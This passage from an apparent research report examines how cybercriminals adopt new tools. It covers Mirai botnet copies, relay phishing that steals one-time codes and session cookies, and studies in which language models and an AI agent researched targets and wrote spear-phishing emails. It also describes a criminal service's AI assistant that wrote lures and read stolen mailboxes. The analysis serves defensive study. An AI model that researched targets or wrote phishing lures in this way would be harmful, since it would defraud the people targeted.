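| Spread | One of the three largest botnets in Storm's time | 33 groups of control servers within five months |

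The comparison slightly favors Mirai's copies, because Mirai's code was already a working criminal tool when it appeared, while Gnutella was only a file-sharing protocol that attackers had to adapt. But that difference probably explains most of the gap, since attackers could download Mirai, whereas they had to build a botnet like Storm.

It is less clear how much harm the release added. According to SecurityWeek, the network company Level 3 estimated that the number of infected devices more than doubled after the code came out, to nearly 500,000. Antonakakis and colleagues counted the devices scanning at the start of each hour and found that, after the release, the sharpest rise came at the end of November. The total then peaked at 600,000, after one variant began to exploit a flaw in home routers. Deutsche Telekom, a German provider whose customers lost service, soon patched its routers,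 and by late February the total had fallen to about 100,000.

This looks like saturation, with the copies mostly competing for the same badly protected devices. Mirai killed rival malware on each device it took, and Mirai botnets attacked 47 of the 484 control-server addresses the researchers had identified. The release certainly multiplied the number of people who could launch a large attack, and the researchers logged more than 15,000 attacks in five months. But the supply of weak devices limited how much these people could do in total.

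Improving the code also mattered less than one might expect. The group that attacked Dyn showed no sign of having improved its malware, yet its control servers drew more traffic at a large American internet provider than any other group's, which roughly indicates that it was the biggest. Another group kept adding passwords to its malware and ranked 19th out of 33.

### Why attackers keep old tools

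*The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) offers an economic explanation for this reluctance to innovate. It considers an attacker who wants to infect large numbers of machines and doesn't much care which. He already has an exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, which works on fewer machines as owners update them. A new exploit would work on more machines, but developing it takes money or effort up front. While the old one still brings in enough, his best choice is to keep using it.

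Their formula for the best time to switch is

*T*\* = (1/δ) · log[ *C*/*r* − (δ/(λ + δ)) · Δθ · *N* ].

*C* is the cost of the new exploit, and *r* is the income from each vulnerable machine. *N* is the total number of target machines, and Δθ is the additional share of them the new exploit would reach. λ is the rate at which owners fix their machines, and δ is how heavily the attacker discounts future income. The attacker waits longer if the exploit is expensive and less time if it reaches many new machines. The formula holds only when the exploit is costly enough to make waiting worthwhile.

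If *C*/*r* is 1,000 and the exploit reaches so few new machines that the second term is negligible, the logarithm means that halving the cost shortens the wait by only about 10%, while cutting it to a hundredth shortens the wait by two thirds. If the model is right, AI tools that make exploits somewhat cheaper would have little effect on the wait, but tools that make them almost free would shorten it a lot.

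Tests of the work-averse attacker model used records from more than a million computers that ran Symantec's security software. The data contain about 2.3 million observations, each based on a pair of successive attacks, and cover up to three years per machine. When two attacks were close together, they usually targeted the same flaw. The second attack became more likely to target a different flaw only after about 800 days. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit. An earlier version of the study based on the same Symantec data, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), estimated an exploit's life at two years.

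These delays are surprisingly long. Research cited in the paper found that fixing 90% of vulnerable systems can take more than six months. If 90% of the remaining vulnerable systems were fixed every six months, fewer than one in 20,000 would still be vulnerable after 800 days. Either many owners never update, or attackers keep using old exploits because it costs them almost nothing. Symantec's data can't settle this because they record attempted attacks, not attackers' earnings.

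The most useful case for thinking about AI at first seemed to contradict the model. According to the model, attackers should rarely bother with a second exploit for the same version of a program, because it reaches no new machines. But they did for Internet Explorer 7. The researchers found that the second exploit was essentially the first with its parts rearranged and its variables renamed. It took almost no work to make, so attackers used it.

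All the coefficients in the full statistical model had the signs the authors predicted, but the model explained only about 13% of the variation in how many machines attackers hit. The authors also accept that there are possible explanations other than work aversion, such as a shortage of people who can write good exploits or difficulty buying the parts of an attack. The data end in 2013 and cover exploits, not botnet designs, so applying the idea to Storm or Mirai is an analogy. It is a reasonable one because operators kept their central servers until defenders began to take them down, and many kept them even then.

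### Skill for rent

Attackers can pay others to do work they want to avoid. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, by Thomas, Huang and colleagues, describes how cybercrime as a whole split into specialised trades over the decade before 2015, much as the spam business did.

Attackers needed little skill because they could buy or rent what they used. Criminals sold access to a thousand infected computers for $100 to $180 in the United States or Britain, and for less than $10 outside the United States and Europe. Blackhole, a popular kit for infecting visitors to a website, cost $1,500 a year. A denial-of-service attack of 100 gigabits per second rented for $200 a day.

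Thomas and colleagues caution that advertised prices don't show how many criminals buy, and they leave that question open. The best evidence that criminals did buy is a finding that services selling infected machines distributed at least 60% of the most prevalent malware families in 2011. That meets the threshold for common use, although it counts malware families, not campaigns.

Published code can push sellers towards this kind of rental. Collier, Clayton and colleagues, in *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, give the example of Zeus, malware that stole banking details. After its source code leaked, nobody could make money selling copies, so some sellers began running it for customers as a service. The leak therefore helped both newcomers who could set up the free code themselves and those who preferred to pay someone to do it.

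Collier and colleagues interviewed people who maintained "booter" services, which launch attacks for a fee, and found the work tedious and much like legitimate system administration. The boredom leads to burnout, and some withdraw their services. AI might ease this bottleneck, since language models are fairly good at answering customers and fixing servers. The change would be hard to detect from outside, because the attacks would look the same.

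### The botnets of 2025 and 2026

Two of the most powerful botnets of 2025 and early 2026 were, like Mirai, built from everyday internet-connected devices. Aisuru, partly based on Mirai's code, consisted largely of routers and cameras. Its attacks reached nearly 30 terabits per second in 2025, almost 50 times the size of the attack on Krebs on Security. Kimwolf, a related botnet, took over around two million Android devices, many of them cheap television boxes.

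Investigators could explain the growth of both Aisuru and Kimwolf without AI. Aisuru expanded after its operators broke into a router manufacturer's update server. Kimwolf reached devices on home networks through commercial proxy services, which route customers' traffic through other people's internet connections. Many of those devices had a debugging feature open to anyone. Faster home connections and the huge number of cheap devices on sale also contributed to the larger attacks, and would have helped attackers with or without AI.

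The operators may well have used language models to write or adapt code, as many programmers do. But beginners had been able to download a working botnet since 2016, and to rent one even earlier, so a chatbot could add little for them. AI could make more difference by finding flaws in routers and cameras and turning them into exploits with almost no effort, because new flaws let attackers into devices that password guessing could not. Mirai's only later surge, in November 2016, came from such a flaw.

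## Phishing that relays one-time codes

Phishers, like botnet operators, tend to keep using a method until defenders block it. For a long time they could pose as someone trustworthy and ask for a password. The standard defence is a second login step, usually a code that expires within about a minute. Attackers had found a way to relay such codes by 2006, but relay phishing became common only in the 2020s, which makes it a possible example of very slow adoption.

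### From AOL to ready-made kits

Phishing got its name on America Online (AOL), an internet service that charged $3.50 an hour in the mid-1990s. *Early Phishing* (Rekouche, 2011) describes how its author and a few other teenagers avoided the fee in 1994 by posing as AOL billing staff and messaging new members to ask them to "verify" their passwords. AOL usually closed the sender's account within five minutes.

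In January 1995 Rekouche released AOHell, a program that sent phishing messages automatically. A user could reach 200 to 300 people before AOL reacted, and a help file explained the scheme to beginners. By September dozens of similar programs existed. Rekouche was writing about his own software from memory, so he may overstate its influence. If he is roughly right, automated phishing spread in well under a year.

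Organised criminals moved into phishing in the early 2000s, and developers began to sell kits, each a complete copy of a bank's or shop's website. In *There is No Free Phish*, Cova, Kruegel and Vigna analysed 503 working kits collected over two months from April 2008. A phisher could set one up by changing the single line of code that specified where to send the stolen data. Many developers gave their kits away, and over a third of the free ones secretly sent a copy of the stolen data to someone else, probably the developer.

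Of the 503 kits, 500 sent stolen data to the phisher by email. Email works for passwords, which can be used later, but is usually too slow for a code that expires in a minute. Two years after the first known relay attacks, almost every kit in the sample was still designed as if a password were enough. The sample leans towards careless phishers, since some of the kits came from servers where their users had forgotten to delete them.

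### How a relay works

An ordinary phishing site copies a real site and records what the victim types. A relay site sits between the victim and the real site and passes messages both ways. The victim enters a password, which the relay forwards. The real site accepts it and asks for a one-time code. The victim enters that too, and the relay forwards it before it expires.

The real site now accepts the login and issues a session cookie, a small piece of data that spares the user from logging in again on every page. The relay keeps a copy. Anyone who has the cookie can use the account until the session ends, even after the code expires. The victim sees the real site's pages, and as Microsoft's *From cookie theft to BEC* (2022) points out, the web address is the only visible difference.

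### From Citibank to 10,000 organisations

In 2006 Citibank gave its business customers small devices that generated one-time passwords. BankTech's *Phishers Beat Citi's Two-Factor Authentication* reported that by July the British company Netcraft had found about 35 phishing sites, all based in Russia, that relayed these passwords to the real bank. Citibank said it knew of no customer losses. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Failure of Two-Factor Authentication* (2006), "I predicted this last year." In April 2007 the researchers' blog Stop-Phishing (2007) noted a similar attack on the Dutch bank ABN Amro.

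A ready-made tool was on sale within months of the Citibank attack. Keizer (2007) reported in January that the security company RSA had found a relay kit selling for about $1,000, when other kits cost up to $200. Buyers needed no technical expertise and could use the kit against dozens of targets. RSA had seen only about a dozen attacks with it but thought there was "a good chance that this will take off".

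Phishing that relays one-time codes did not take off for many years. According to Malwarebytes' *Intercepting 2FA* (2022), the first criminal kits with features for defeating a second login step appeared in 2017. Free relay toolkits also appeared on public code-sharing sites around then, so 2017 is a reasonable approximate date for when the technique became cheaply available.

Kondracki, Amin Azad and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of relay phishing sites in *Catching Transparent Phish*. Their detector relied partly on timing, because a relay can answer a new connection itself but has to fetch the page from the real site, which adds a delay. From March 2020 to March 2021 they checked 841,711 web pages, mostly at addresses that resembled those of well-known brands. The detector flagged 7,081 sites, and the researchers removed 5,861 of them by hand, mostly unused addresses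 held by a parking service. The remaining 1,220 were relay sites, about 100 a month, and the monthly number tended to rise.

Relays also stay off blocklists longer than ordinary phishing sites, because the toolkits can show the malicious page only to the intended victim and send everyone else somewhere harmless. Only 43.7% of relay domains appeared on any of the blocklists the researchers checked, and listing took a week on average, compared with about nine hours for ordinary sites.

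In July 2022 Microsoft described a campaign that had used one of the free toolkits to target more than 10,000 organisations since September 2021. In some cases the attackers began trying to divert payments within five minutes of stealing a session. They carried out the payment fraud by hand, returning to the mailbox every few hours to look for conversations about invoices.

### Relays for rent

Criminals then began subscribing to relays that others ran for them. One such service, Tycoon 2FA, appeared in August 2023. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, says the service's operators sold it through private channels on the messaging app Telegram. By mid-2025 it accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked, including more than 30 million emails in one month, according to Microsoft's *Defending the gates* (2026). Microsoft links it to an estimated 96,000 victims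 since 2023.

Relay phishing was therefore in common use by August 2023 if routine sale as a service is enough to qualify, or by mid-2025 if it must account for half of measured attacks. The mid-2025 date is based on one company's filters and on counts of emails rather than campaigns. The lag before common use was six to eight years from the free toolkits of about 2017, or 16 to 19 years from the $1,000 kit of January 2007.

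Police and companies have acted against these services with mixed results. In September 2025 they disrupted RaccoonO365, Tycoon 2FA's main competitor. On 4 March 2026 Microsoft, Europol and police in six countries acted against Tycoon 2FA, and Microsoft seized 330 of its domains. CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* reports that activity fell to 25% of its previous level for two days and then recovered fully. Some of its infrastructure had survived, and nobody had reported an arrest. Microsoft argues that repeated action still raises costs and stops any one service from staying dominant, but it also observes that disrupting one popular tool often drives customers to another, and that Tycoon 2FA had gained customers this way.

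Even so, simpler phishing has survived. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (August 2026) found that most of the phishing kits it identified build their pages with known, straightforward techniques.

There is no clear date when relays began to increase harm. Tycoon 2FA had real victims, but many of them might have lost their passwords to an ordinary phishing kit if they had not had a second login step. APWG's count of phishing attacks barely rose between 2024 and 2025, when relays were already widespread. Relays may still have had a large effect by keeping harm level, because without them the spread of second login steps should have made phishing much less profitable.

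### Why it took so long

One possible reason for the delay is that relaying was too hard for most phishers. It became easier when free toolkits automated work that attackers had once done themselves. Kondracki and colleagues found that one toolkit obtained its own security certificates and let "even the least technically adept" run a campaign. Subscription services then took over nearly all of the remaining work.

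But difficulty alone is a poor explanation, because an easy kit was on sale in January 2007 and hardly anyone used it. Its price seems too low to have deterred criminals who were robbing bank accounts. This evidence is uncertain, though, because Paul Ducklin of the security company Sophos said in Computerwoche's *Phishing toolkit reels in content punters* that it was unknown whether the kit could capture and reuse one-time codes or only copied live web pages. If it only copied pages, an easy tool for relaying codes may not have existed for another decade.

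Attackers took up Mirai's published code within weeks. Relay toolkits were also free and public, yet three or more years later researchers were finding only about 100 relay sites a month, so something other than access to the software was holding phishers back.

The most likely explanation is a lack of demand, since a relay is worth the trouble only if many victims have a second login step. Suppose a share *a* of accounts has one, it always stops an ordinary phishing kit, and all victims are equally easy to fool. Out of every 100 people who fall for the message, an ordinary kit captures 100 × (1 − *a*) accounts and a relay captures all 100. The relay's relative gain is *a*/(1 − *a*). If 5% of accounts have a second step, the relay captures about 5% more accounts. At 22% it captures 28% more, at 41% it captures 69% more, and at 80% it captures five times as many. A phisher who fits the work-averse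 attacker model would ignore relays at first but have a strong incentive to use them as second login steps became common.

The available figures show the second login step and relay attacks growing together:

| Period | Second login step | Relay attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2007 | Business customers of Citibank; some European banks | About 35 sites against Citibank; about a dozen attacks with the $1,000 kit |
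| 2020–2022 | 22% of organisations using Microsoft's cloud login service (end of 2021) | 1,220 sites in a year; a campaign aimed at over 10,000 organisations |
| 2024–2025 | 41% of Microsoft's enterprise customers (2024) | One service behind 62% of phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked (mid-2025) |

The 22% figure comes from Microsoft, and ITPro's *Microsoft logs 600 million identity attacks per day* reports the 41% from Microsoft's 2024 report. The two figures may use slightly different definitions. Both count organisations, not accounts, and an organisation can have the second step for only some of its staff.

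Three rough data points for each trend cannot prove that one caused the other. Free certificates, cloud email and a mature market in criminal services arrived over the same years, and any of them could have helped relay attacks spread. Causation may also run the other way, since companies hit by phishing have good reason to add a login step. A better test would compare similar services that began requiring a second login step at different times and see whether relay attacks followed each change.

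The first known wave of relay attacks hit Citibank's business customers in the same year that they received their password devices. The next known target, ABN Amro, was in the Netherlands, where banks had used a second login step for years, according to The Register's *Phishers rip into two-factor authentication* (2006). These cases only partly support the demand explanation. Attackers did build relays where they needed them, but Dutch and Scandinavian banks had been worth robbing for some time, and there is little sign of relays there before 2006. Perhaps phishers went after the many banks with weaker logins instead.

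Help Net Security's *What Microsoft's 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement* reports that more than 97% of attacks on logins in Microsoft's 2025 data were attempts to guess passwords. In a summary of the same report, the security company SOCRadar puts relays, stolen session tokens and a few similar techniques together at under 3%. These figures are consistent with the 62% for Tycoon 2FA, which is a share of phishing only. Because guessing is automated and nearly free, a count of attempts greatly exaggerates how many attackers depend on it. Still, relays became the normal way to phish, though most attacks on accounts use other methods.

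Attackers probably delayed relaying until about 2020 mostly because they had little need for it. Ease of use matters more in explaining the rapid adoption that followed, because renting a relay let thousands of customers switch within two years once they had a reason to. Microsoft gave a similar explanation in 2022, writing that the effectiveness of the second login step "is why AiTM phishing emerged in the first place" (AiTM is its term for relaying). If this is right, a period of little use after a tool becomes available is weak evidence about whether the tool works. The older method may still be profitable, and a change in defences can make it less so.

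### Passkeys and the attacker's next choice

A passkey replaces the password and code with a cryptographic key that the user's device or password manager holds. The device proves that it has the key by answering a challenge from the site, and the answer is tied to the site's web address. A relay has a different address, so it has nothing useful to forward. Kondracki and colleagues recommended hardware security keys that work on this principle. They protect people who don't notice that they are on the wrong page, whereas those people could still type in a one-time code.

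Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) urges people to adopt this kind of phishing-resistant login and states that a second login step can block over 99% of attacks on identity. That figure is weak evidence for passkeys in particular, because if over 97% of such attacks are password guesses, almost any second step would stop nearly all of them. The case for passkeys rests on their design, which resists phishing.

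An attacker can try to get around a passkey by making the site accept a weaker login method. IntelFusions' *Phishing service switches off security keys to beat MFA* (2026) describes a relay service that the security company CloudSEK found in June 2026. The service's login pages disable security keys, so victims fall back on a login method that the relay can intercept. CloudSEK got into the service's control panel and found 4,148 stolen session cookies and records from 461 organisations. A passkey therefore gives much less protection if the account also accepts a code.

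Attackers can also have the victim log in to the genuine site. Smart TVs and printers have no proper keyboard, so some services let a user approve such a device by entering a short code on a phone or computer. An attacker can request a code and persuade the victim to enter it, which gives the attacker's device access. Login methods that check the site's address do not prevent this, because the victim is on the real website.

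EvilTokens sold this technique as a service from February 2026, for $1,500 and then $500 a month. By September it had compromised more than 12,000 inboxes at over 10,000 organisations, according to *Microsoft disrupts AI phishing kit that hit 12,000 inboxes* (IntelFusions, 2026). *Microsoft takes down AI-boosted phishing tool that hit 12,000 accounts* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Microsoft then helped take it offline and that police arrested two people. This method spread much faster than code relaying had, probably because the customers, sales channels and money-laundering services were already in place.

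The service included an AI assistant that wrote the lures and read stolen mailboxes to work out who could move money. Attackers in the 2021 campaign had spent days on that kind of reading. The assistant probably saved the service's customers a good deal of labour, but they got into accounts through a weakness in a login procedure, which they could have exploited without AI. *AI makes cybercrime faster, cheaper & harder to spot* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a similar pattern from the security company ReliaQuest, which saw AI-assisted campaigns set up 30 to 40 web domains at once for this kind of phishing.

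*Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise* (Ramakrishnan, Vaghela and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who used passkeys as a pretext to take over accounts, then added their own login methods to keep access. They did not need to break the cryptography behind passkeys. As more accounts stop accepting weaker login methods, phishing will probably depend less on copying websites and more on persuading people to approve requests.

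## Spear phishing and its automation

Most phishing goes out in bulk. Spear phishing targets one person or a small group with a tailored message, which might mention a colleague or a current project. Such messages fool a larger share of recipients, but someone has to research the targets first. Language models can now do that research and write the email for a few cents. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) argues more generally that models make profitable some attacks that used to cost too much, because they can make sense of unfamiliar data without human help. This could well apply to spear phishing, since cost is the usual explanation for why attackers have done so little of it.

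### Why most attackers choose scale

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, developed that explanation in several papers. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) distinguishes attacks by how their cost grows with the number of targets. A bulk attack costs about the same however many people it reaches, while a targeted attack takes effort for each person, so reaching twice as many people costs twice as much.

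Suppose an attacker contacts *N* people at a cost of *c* each, a share *Y* of them fall for it, and the average victim brings in *V*. Then

profit = *N* × (*Y* × *V* − *c*),

and the attack pays only if *V* is greater than *c*/*Y*.

Herley applies this reasoning to Storm's pharmacy campaign. He assumes that it broke even, so sending its 350 million messages cost about $2,800, the amount it took in orders. A targeted attacker who spends an hour on each person, at the American minimum wage of $7.25, reaches 386 people for the same money. If she also sold $100 baskets of pills, she would need one recipient in 14 to buy in order to break even, compared with one in 12.4 million for Storm.

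The next table varies the cost of tailoring. It assumes that one recipient in 1,000 falls for the message.

| Cost per email | People reached for $2,800 | Income needed per victim |
|---|---|---|
| $7.25 (an hour's work) | 386 | $7,250 |
| $1 | 2,800 | $1,000 |
| $0.03 | 93,333 | $30 |
| $0.000008 (Storm's bulk email) | 350 million | under 1 cent |

An attacker who spends $7.25 on each email has to find victims with thousands of dollars to lose. If an email costs three cents, almost anyone with a bank account could be worth targeting, although bulk email still reaches 3,750 times as many people for the same money.

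A higher success rate per email does not make up for such a difference in reach. Herley cites an experiment in which 16% of people fell for generic phishing and 72% for a tailored version, 4.5 times as many. If tailoring had raised Storm's sales by the same factor, each message would have earned about $0.00003 more. Tailoring would have been profitable only if it cost less than that, and three cents is about 1,000 times as much. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives a simpler example. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally give an attacker access to their bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

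Bulk attackers also flood the market with stolen passwords and hijacked computers, which lowers prices while the targeted attacker's cost per victim stays the same. She therefore needs victims who are worth much more than average, and a way to recognise them. Wealth is concentrated enough to make this possible, since fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, according to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*. For the same reason, almost no one else is worth her effort.

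### Why a bad email can be good business

Many scam emails tell stories that seem likely to put off potential victims. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, found that 51% of the scam emails collected on one website described a fortune in Nigeria and another 34% described one elsewhere in West Africa. Many people associate such stories with fraud, so a scammer who wanted as many replies as possible would set the story somewhere else.

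Herley's answer is that replies are expensive. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but each person who answers needs a long correspondence, and most of them eventually see through the scam and pay nothing. His formula for the expected profit is

profit = *N* × [*d* × *t* × *G* − (1 − *d*) × *f* × *C*].

Here *N* is the number of people, and *d* is the share who would pay if the scammer pursued them. He pursues a share *t* of those who would pay and a share *f* of those who would not. Each success earns him *G*, and each failure costs him *C*. If he pursues everyone, *t* and *f* are both 1, and he makes money only if *d* is greater than *C*/(*G* + *C*). If one person in 100 would pay, a success has to earn more than 99 times what a failure costs.

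A far-fetched story puts off people who would have backed out later. Suppose a plausible email draws 10,000 replies, 50 of them from people who would pay, and a far-fetched one draws 500 replies, 30 of them from people who would pay. Each success earns $2,000 and each failed conversation costs $20 in labour. The plausible email then loses $99,000, while the far-fetched one makes $50,600 because it leads to far fewer failed conversations.

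If a chatbot held the conversations for ten cents each, the plausible email would make about $99,000 and the far-fetched one about $60,000. With these invented numbers, the plausible email becomes the better choice once a failed conversation costs less than about $4.20. Cheap automated replies should therefore lead scammers to write more believable emails, which researchers could test by comparing old and new scam emails. Herley's argument shows that an implausible story can be profitable, but not that scammers choose one for that reason.

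The formula also explains why attackers have trouble choosing whom to target. In one of Herley's examples, a success earns nine times what a failure costs, and the attacker can guess fairly well who will pay. If one person in ten would pay, his best strategy reaches 82% of those who would. If one in 100 would, it reaches only 34%, and the number of victims falls by a factor of almost 24. A language model that reads public profiles might improve his guesses. But he needs many past victims to learn which details identify a likely one, and he lacks them when victims are rare.

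### What the experiments found

The first of three field experiments, described in *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2024), had 112 participants recruited around university campuses. The researchers told them to expect marketing emails, then sent them an offer of a Starbucks gift card. One group got an existing phishing email, and a second got one written by GPT-4, an OpenAI model. A third got an email that the researchers wrote using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making deceptive messages credible and relevant. For the fourth group, the researchers used the V-Triad to guide GPT-4.

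Everyone in a group got essentially the same email, so this experiment mainly tested whether a model could write for a known audience and did not test automated research on individuals. GPT-4 did better than the existing phishing email but worse than people who used the V-Triad. Each group has a range of click rates because only 77 participants answered the follow-up messages. The lower figure counts everyone, and the higher one leaves out people who neither clicked nor answered. The emails also had a footer that mentioned the study, though only one participant commented on it.

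Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, automated the research on targets as well. Their 101 participants gave their university affiliation and field when they signed up. An AI agent then searched the web for each person and built a profile, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, wrote the email. The agent's profiles were accurate and detailed enough in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. Fully automated emails got clicks from 54% of recipients, the same as emails written by human experts.

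That tie is weaker evidence than it looks. With about 25 people in each group, the true rate for the automated emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 71%. The experts wrote one email, about a research project, and sent it to their whole group. The experiment therefore compared emails that a model tailored to each recipient with a good email that people wrote for a group. A formatting mistake also turned a large block of the experts' text into a link for 11 of the 24 recipients, and eight of those 11 clicked.

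Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test on 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular security training. Their software entered each person's email address into a search engine and read the first five results. Models running on the researchers' own hardware summarised the results, picked a suitable fake sender and wrote the email. One graphics processor needed about 45 seconds per email. For comparison, a senior researcher tailored emails to 100 people by hand, with five minutes to research each person and two to write each email.

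The table shows the share of people who clicked in each experiment. The rates can't be compared between experiments because the recipients and conditions differed.

| Type of email | Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | Heiding and colleagues, 2026 | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic or existing phishing | 19–28% | 12% | 3.9% |
| Model, no human editing | 30–44% | 54% | 10.0% |
| People | 69–79% | 54% | 24.2% |
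| Model with human help | 43–81% | 56% | not tested |

Czybik and colleagues found no meaningful difference in click rates between generic emails written by a person (4.1%) and by a model (3.7%). Tailored emails almost tripled the click rate, but part of that gain comes from comparing different people. The tailored emails went only to people about whom the search had found something, while most generic emails went to people with no public information. Generic emails also went to 600 people with public information, and on average about 5.9% of them clicked. Tailored emails drew clicks from 10.4% of the people they reached, about 1.8 times the rate for generic emails in that group. The 5.9% figure is rough because it averages groups of only about 100 people each.

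More information about a person did not make the models' emails more effective either. People with short or medium-length profiles clicked on 12 to 13% of tailored emails, while those with the longest profiles clicked on only 6.3%, about the same rate as for generic emails. The models paraphrased long profiles more and left out concrete details. People with a large public presence may also be warier, though they responded to generic emails only slightly less often.

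The conditions could have biased the results in either direction. The university warned staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably reduced clicks. It also set its spam filter to accept email from the researchers' server, so the filter could not block the messages as coming from a suspicious sender. The models were small, and better ones would probably do better. In an informal trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles.

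### From clicks to money

The three research teams conclude that automation makes spear phishing much cheaper. Czybik and colleagues spent about $120 on emails to 4,010 people, or three cents each. In the 2026 study by Heiding and colleagues, a person needed about 34 minutes to research one target and write the email, while the automated tool cost about four cents in model fees.

The 2024 study also forecast that automated research would make spear phishing nearly as cheap as mass phishing. It calculated how much a successful attack would have to earn to cover the attacker's time. With 112 targets, the figure was $4.60 for manual spear phishing and $0.12 for full automation. With a million targets, it fell to about a thousandth of a cent, because the calculation assumed that extra targets cost nothing. The 2026 study put the actual cost at five cents per email, including one cent for fresh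 web domains, since filters start to block a domain after about 100 emails. At a 54% click rate, that is about nine cents per click, roughly 7,000 times the forecast. Automated tailoring is cheap compared with an hour of work, but it still adds a cost for each target, while bulk email adds almost none.

Tailoring therefore pays only if the extra clicks earn more than it costs. If *s* is the share of emails that reach an inbox, and *p* and *g* are the click rates for tailored and generic emails, each click has to earn at least

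*c* / [*s* × (*p* − *g*)].

The next table uses the click rates from Czybik and colleagues, including 5.9% for generic emails. The two hourly wages come from the 2026 study by Heiding and colleagues, which uses $2.25 for the global average and $34.55 for the United States.

| Who tailors the email | Cost per email | Income needed per click if every email arrives | If one in ten arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
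| Model | $0.03 | $0.67 | $6.70 |
| Person on the global average wage | $0.26 | $1.40 | $14 |
| Person on the American average wage | $4.03 | $22 | $220 |

Storm earned about $0.26 per visit to its shop, so tailoring its emails with a model would have cost more than it brought in. Stealing passwords is probably more lucrative. Heiding and colleagues assume that a successful phish earns $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to one, which makes a click worth about $3.20. At that value, tailoring with a model would be well worth the cost if every email arrived, but not if only one in ten did. This assumes that filters stop tailored and generic emails at the same rate. If they stop more of the generic ones, which are easier to recognise as a batch, tailoring does better than the table shows.

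If a click is worth more than about $1.70, spear phishing by a person on the global average wage earns more per target than spear phishing by the model, because targets click on human-written emails more often. The model's advantage is speed, which matters most to attackers with many targets.

Heiding and colleagues took the 2.35% from marketing, where it is the median share of clicks that lead to a sale, because nobody had a credible figure for phishing. They also tried 0.6% and 7.9%. Developing the tool would cost about $16,000, and an attacker paying the global average wage would recover that after about 2,800 targets at the highest rate, 9,900 at the middle one and 46,000 at the lowest. But full automation earned the most per hour at all three rates.

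Their model also leaves out the work that follows a click, which they say probably makes phishing look more profitable than it is. In their middle case, the attacker sends about 79 automated emails for each one that pays. At American wages, those emails cost about $50. The remaining $86 of the $136 would pay for two and a half hours of work on each victim. At the global average wage, the remaining money would pay for 57 hours. The omitted work could therefore wipe out the profit for an American attacker but not for a poorly paid one.

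In a later paper, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley explains that banks can reverse most transfers once someone reports a fraud. Thieves therefore use mules, people who receive the stolen money and pass it on in a form that the bank cannot reverse. A mule is useful only once or twice before the transfers start to bounce, so Herley concludes that the supply of mules limits the trade in stolen passwords. If he is right, a tool that doubles the number of stolen passwords would mostly lower their price.

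This limit was probably stricter when Herley wrote. Ransomware gangs now avoid it by taking cryptocurrency. They need only one employee's click to get into a company, and Czybik and colleagues stress that a single compromise is often enough. Spies don't need mules because they want information, not money. Easier tailoring of messages should therefore help ransomware gangs and intelligence services sooner than it helps people who empty ordinary bank accounts.

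Phishing emails may become harder to deliver if defenders use models too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of the phishing emails that Heiding and colleagues showed it, including all those written by AI models, and none of the legitimate ones. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 15%, far too high for a working mail system. The researchers estimate that screening 1,000 emails costs $3 to $9, which is less per email than an attacker pays to write one, but a defender has to screen all the mail. Ordinary filters offer less protection against the wording itself. The university's commercial filter flagged one of the 3,949 emails that Czybik and colleagues exposed to it.

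### What attackers have been seen doing

Czybik and colleagues cite an estimate by Barracuda that spear phishing makes up only 0.1% of phishing emails but is involved in 66% of data breaches. Barracuda sells email security, and its figures depend on what it counts as spear phishing. Still, the pattern fits Herley's model, in which attackers tailor few emails and send them where the rewards are high. If automation were ending the trade-off between tailoring and volume, the 0.1% share should rise sharply, and repeating the count with the same definition would show this.

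The best measurements of machine-written email do not show how often attackers use models to tailor messages to their targets. Hao and colleagues estimate that models wrote at least 14% of business email compromise messages, but this figure does not show whether a model researched the recipient or only corrected a fraudster's grammar. The figures from Hoxhunt and KnowBe4 for 2025 likewise count signs of AI use, not tailoring.

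The AI assistant that read stolen mailboxes for customers of the phishing service EvilTokens is more direct evidence, since real criminals used it to automate targeting. It deals with Herley's problem of recognising valuable victims better than a web search does, because a mailbox shows who approves payments. But the assistant did this work after the break-in, so the case does not show criminals using public information, as the experiments did, to tailor the first email to thousands of strangers.

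Machine-tailored phishing has therefore been cheap since 2024 at the latest, but these measurements do not show whether or when it became common. They could easily miss it, because a victim who reports such an email cannot tell that a model researched them.

Loss figures cannot fill the gap either. Heiding and colleagues cite FBI data showing that phishing incidents rose by more than 200% between 2019 and 2023, but most of that period came before ChatGPT. A mail provider could measure tailoring more directly by checking how often phishing emails contain correct personal details about their recipients, and whether a single sender does this for thousands of people at once. To measure uplift, it would also need to know how many of those people lost money.

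## Impersonating executives, from email to cloned voices

A fraudster who knows which employee pays the bills can often steal from a company by asking for money in someone else's name. This is called business email compromise, and Americans have reported losing more than $2 billion to it every year since 2021. For most of its history, fraudsters have needed nothing more advanced than a convincing email or phone call. They can now also use software to clone an executive's voice from a recording and fake the executive's face on video. Because the fraud already worked well without these tools, it is a useful test of whether a striking new technique adds harm or only changes how criminals commit the fraud.

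### A simple and expensive fraud

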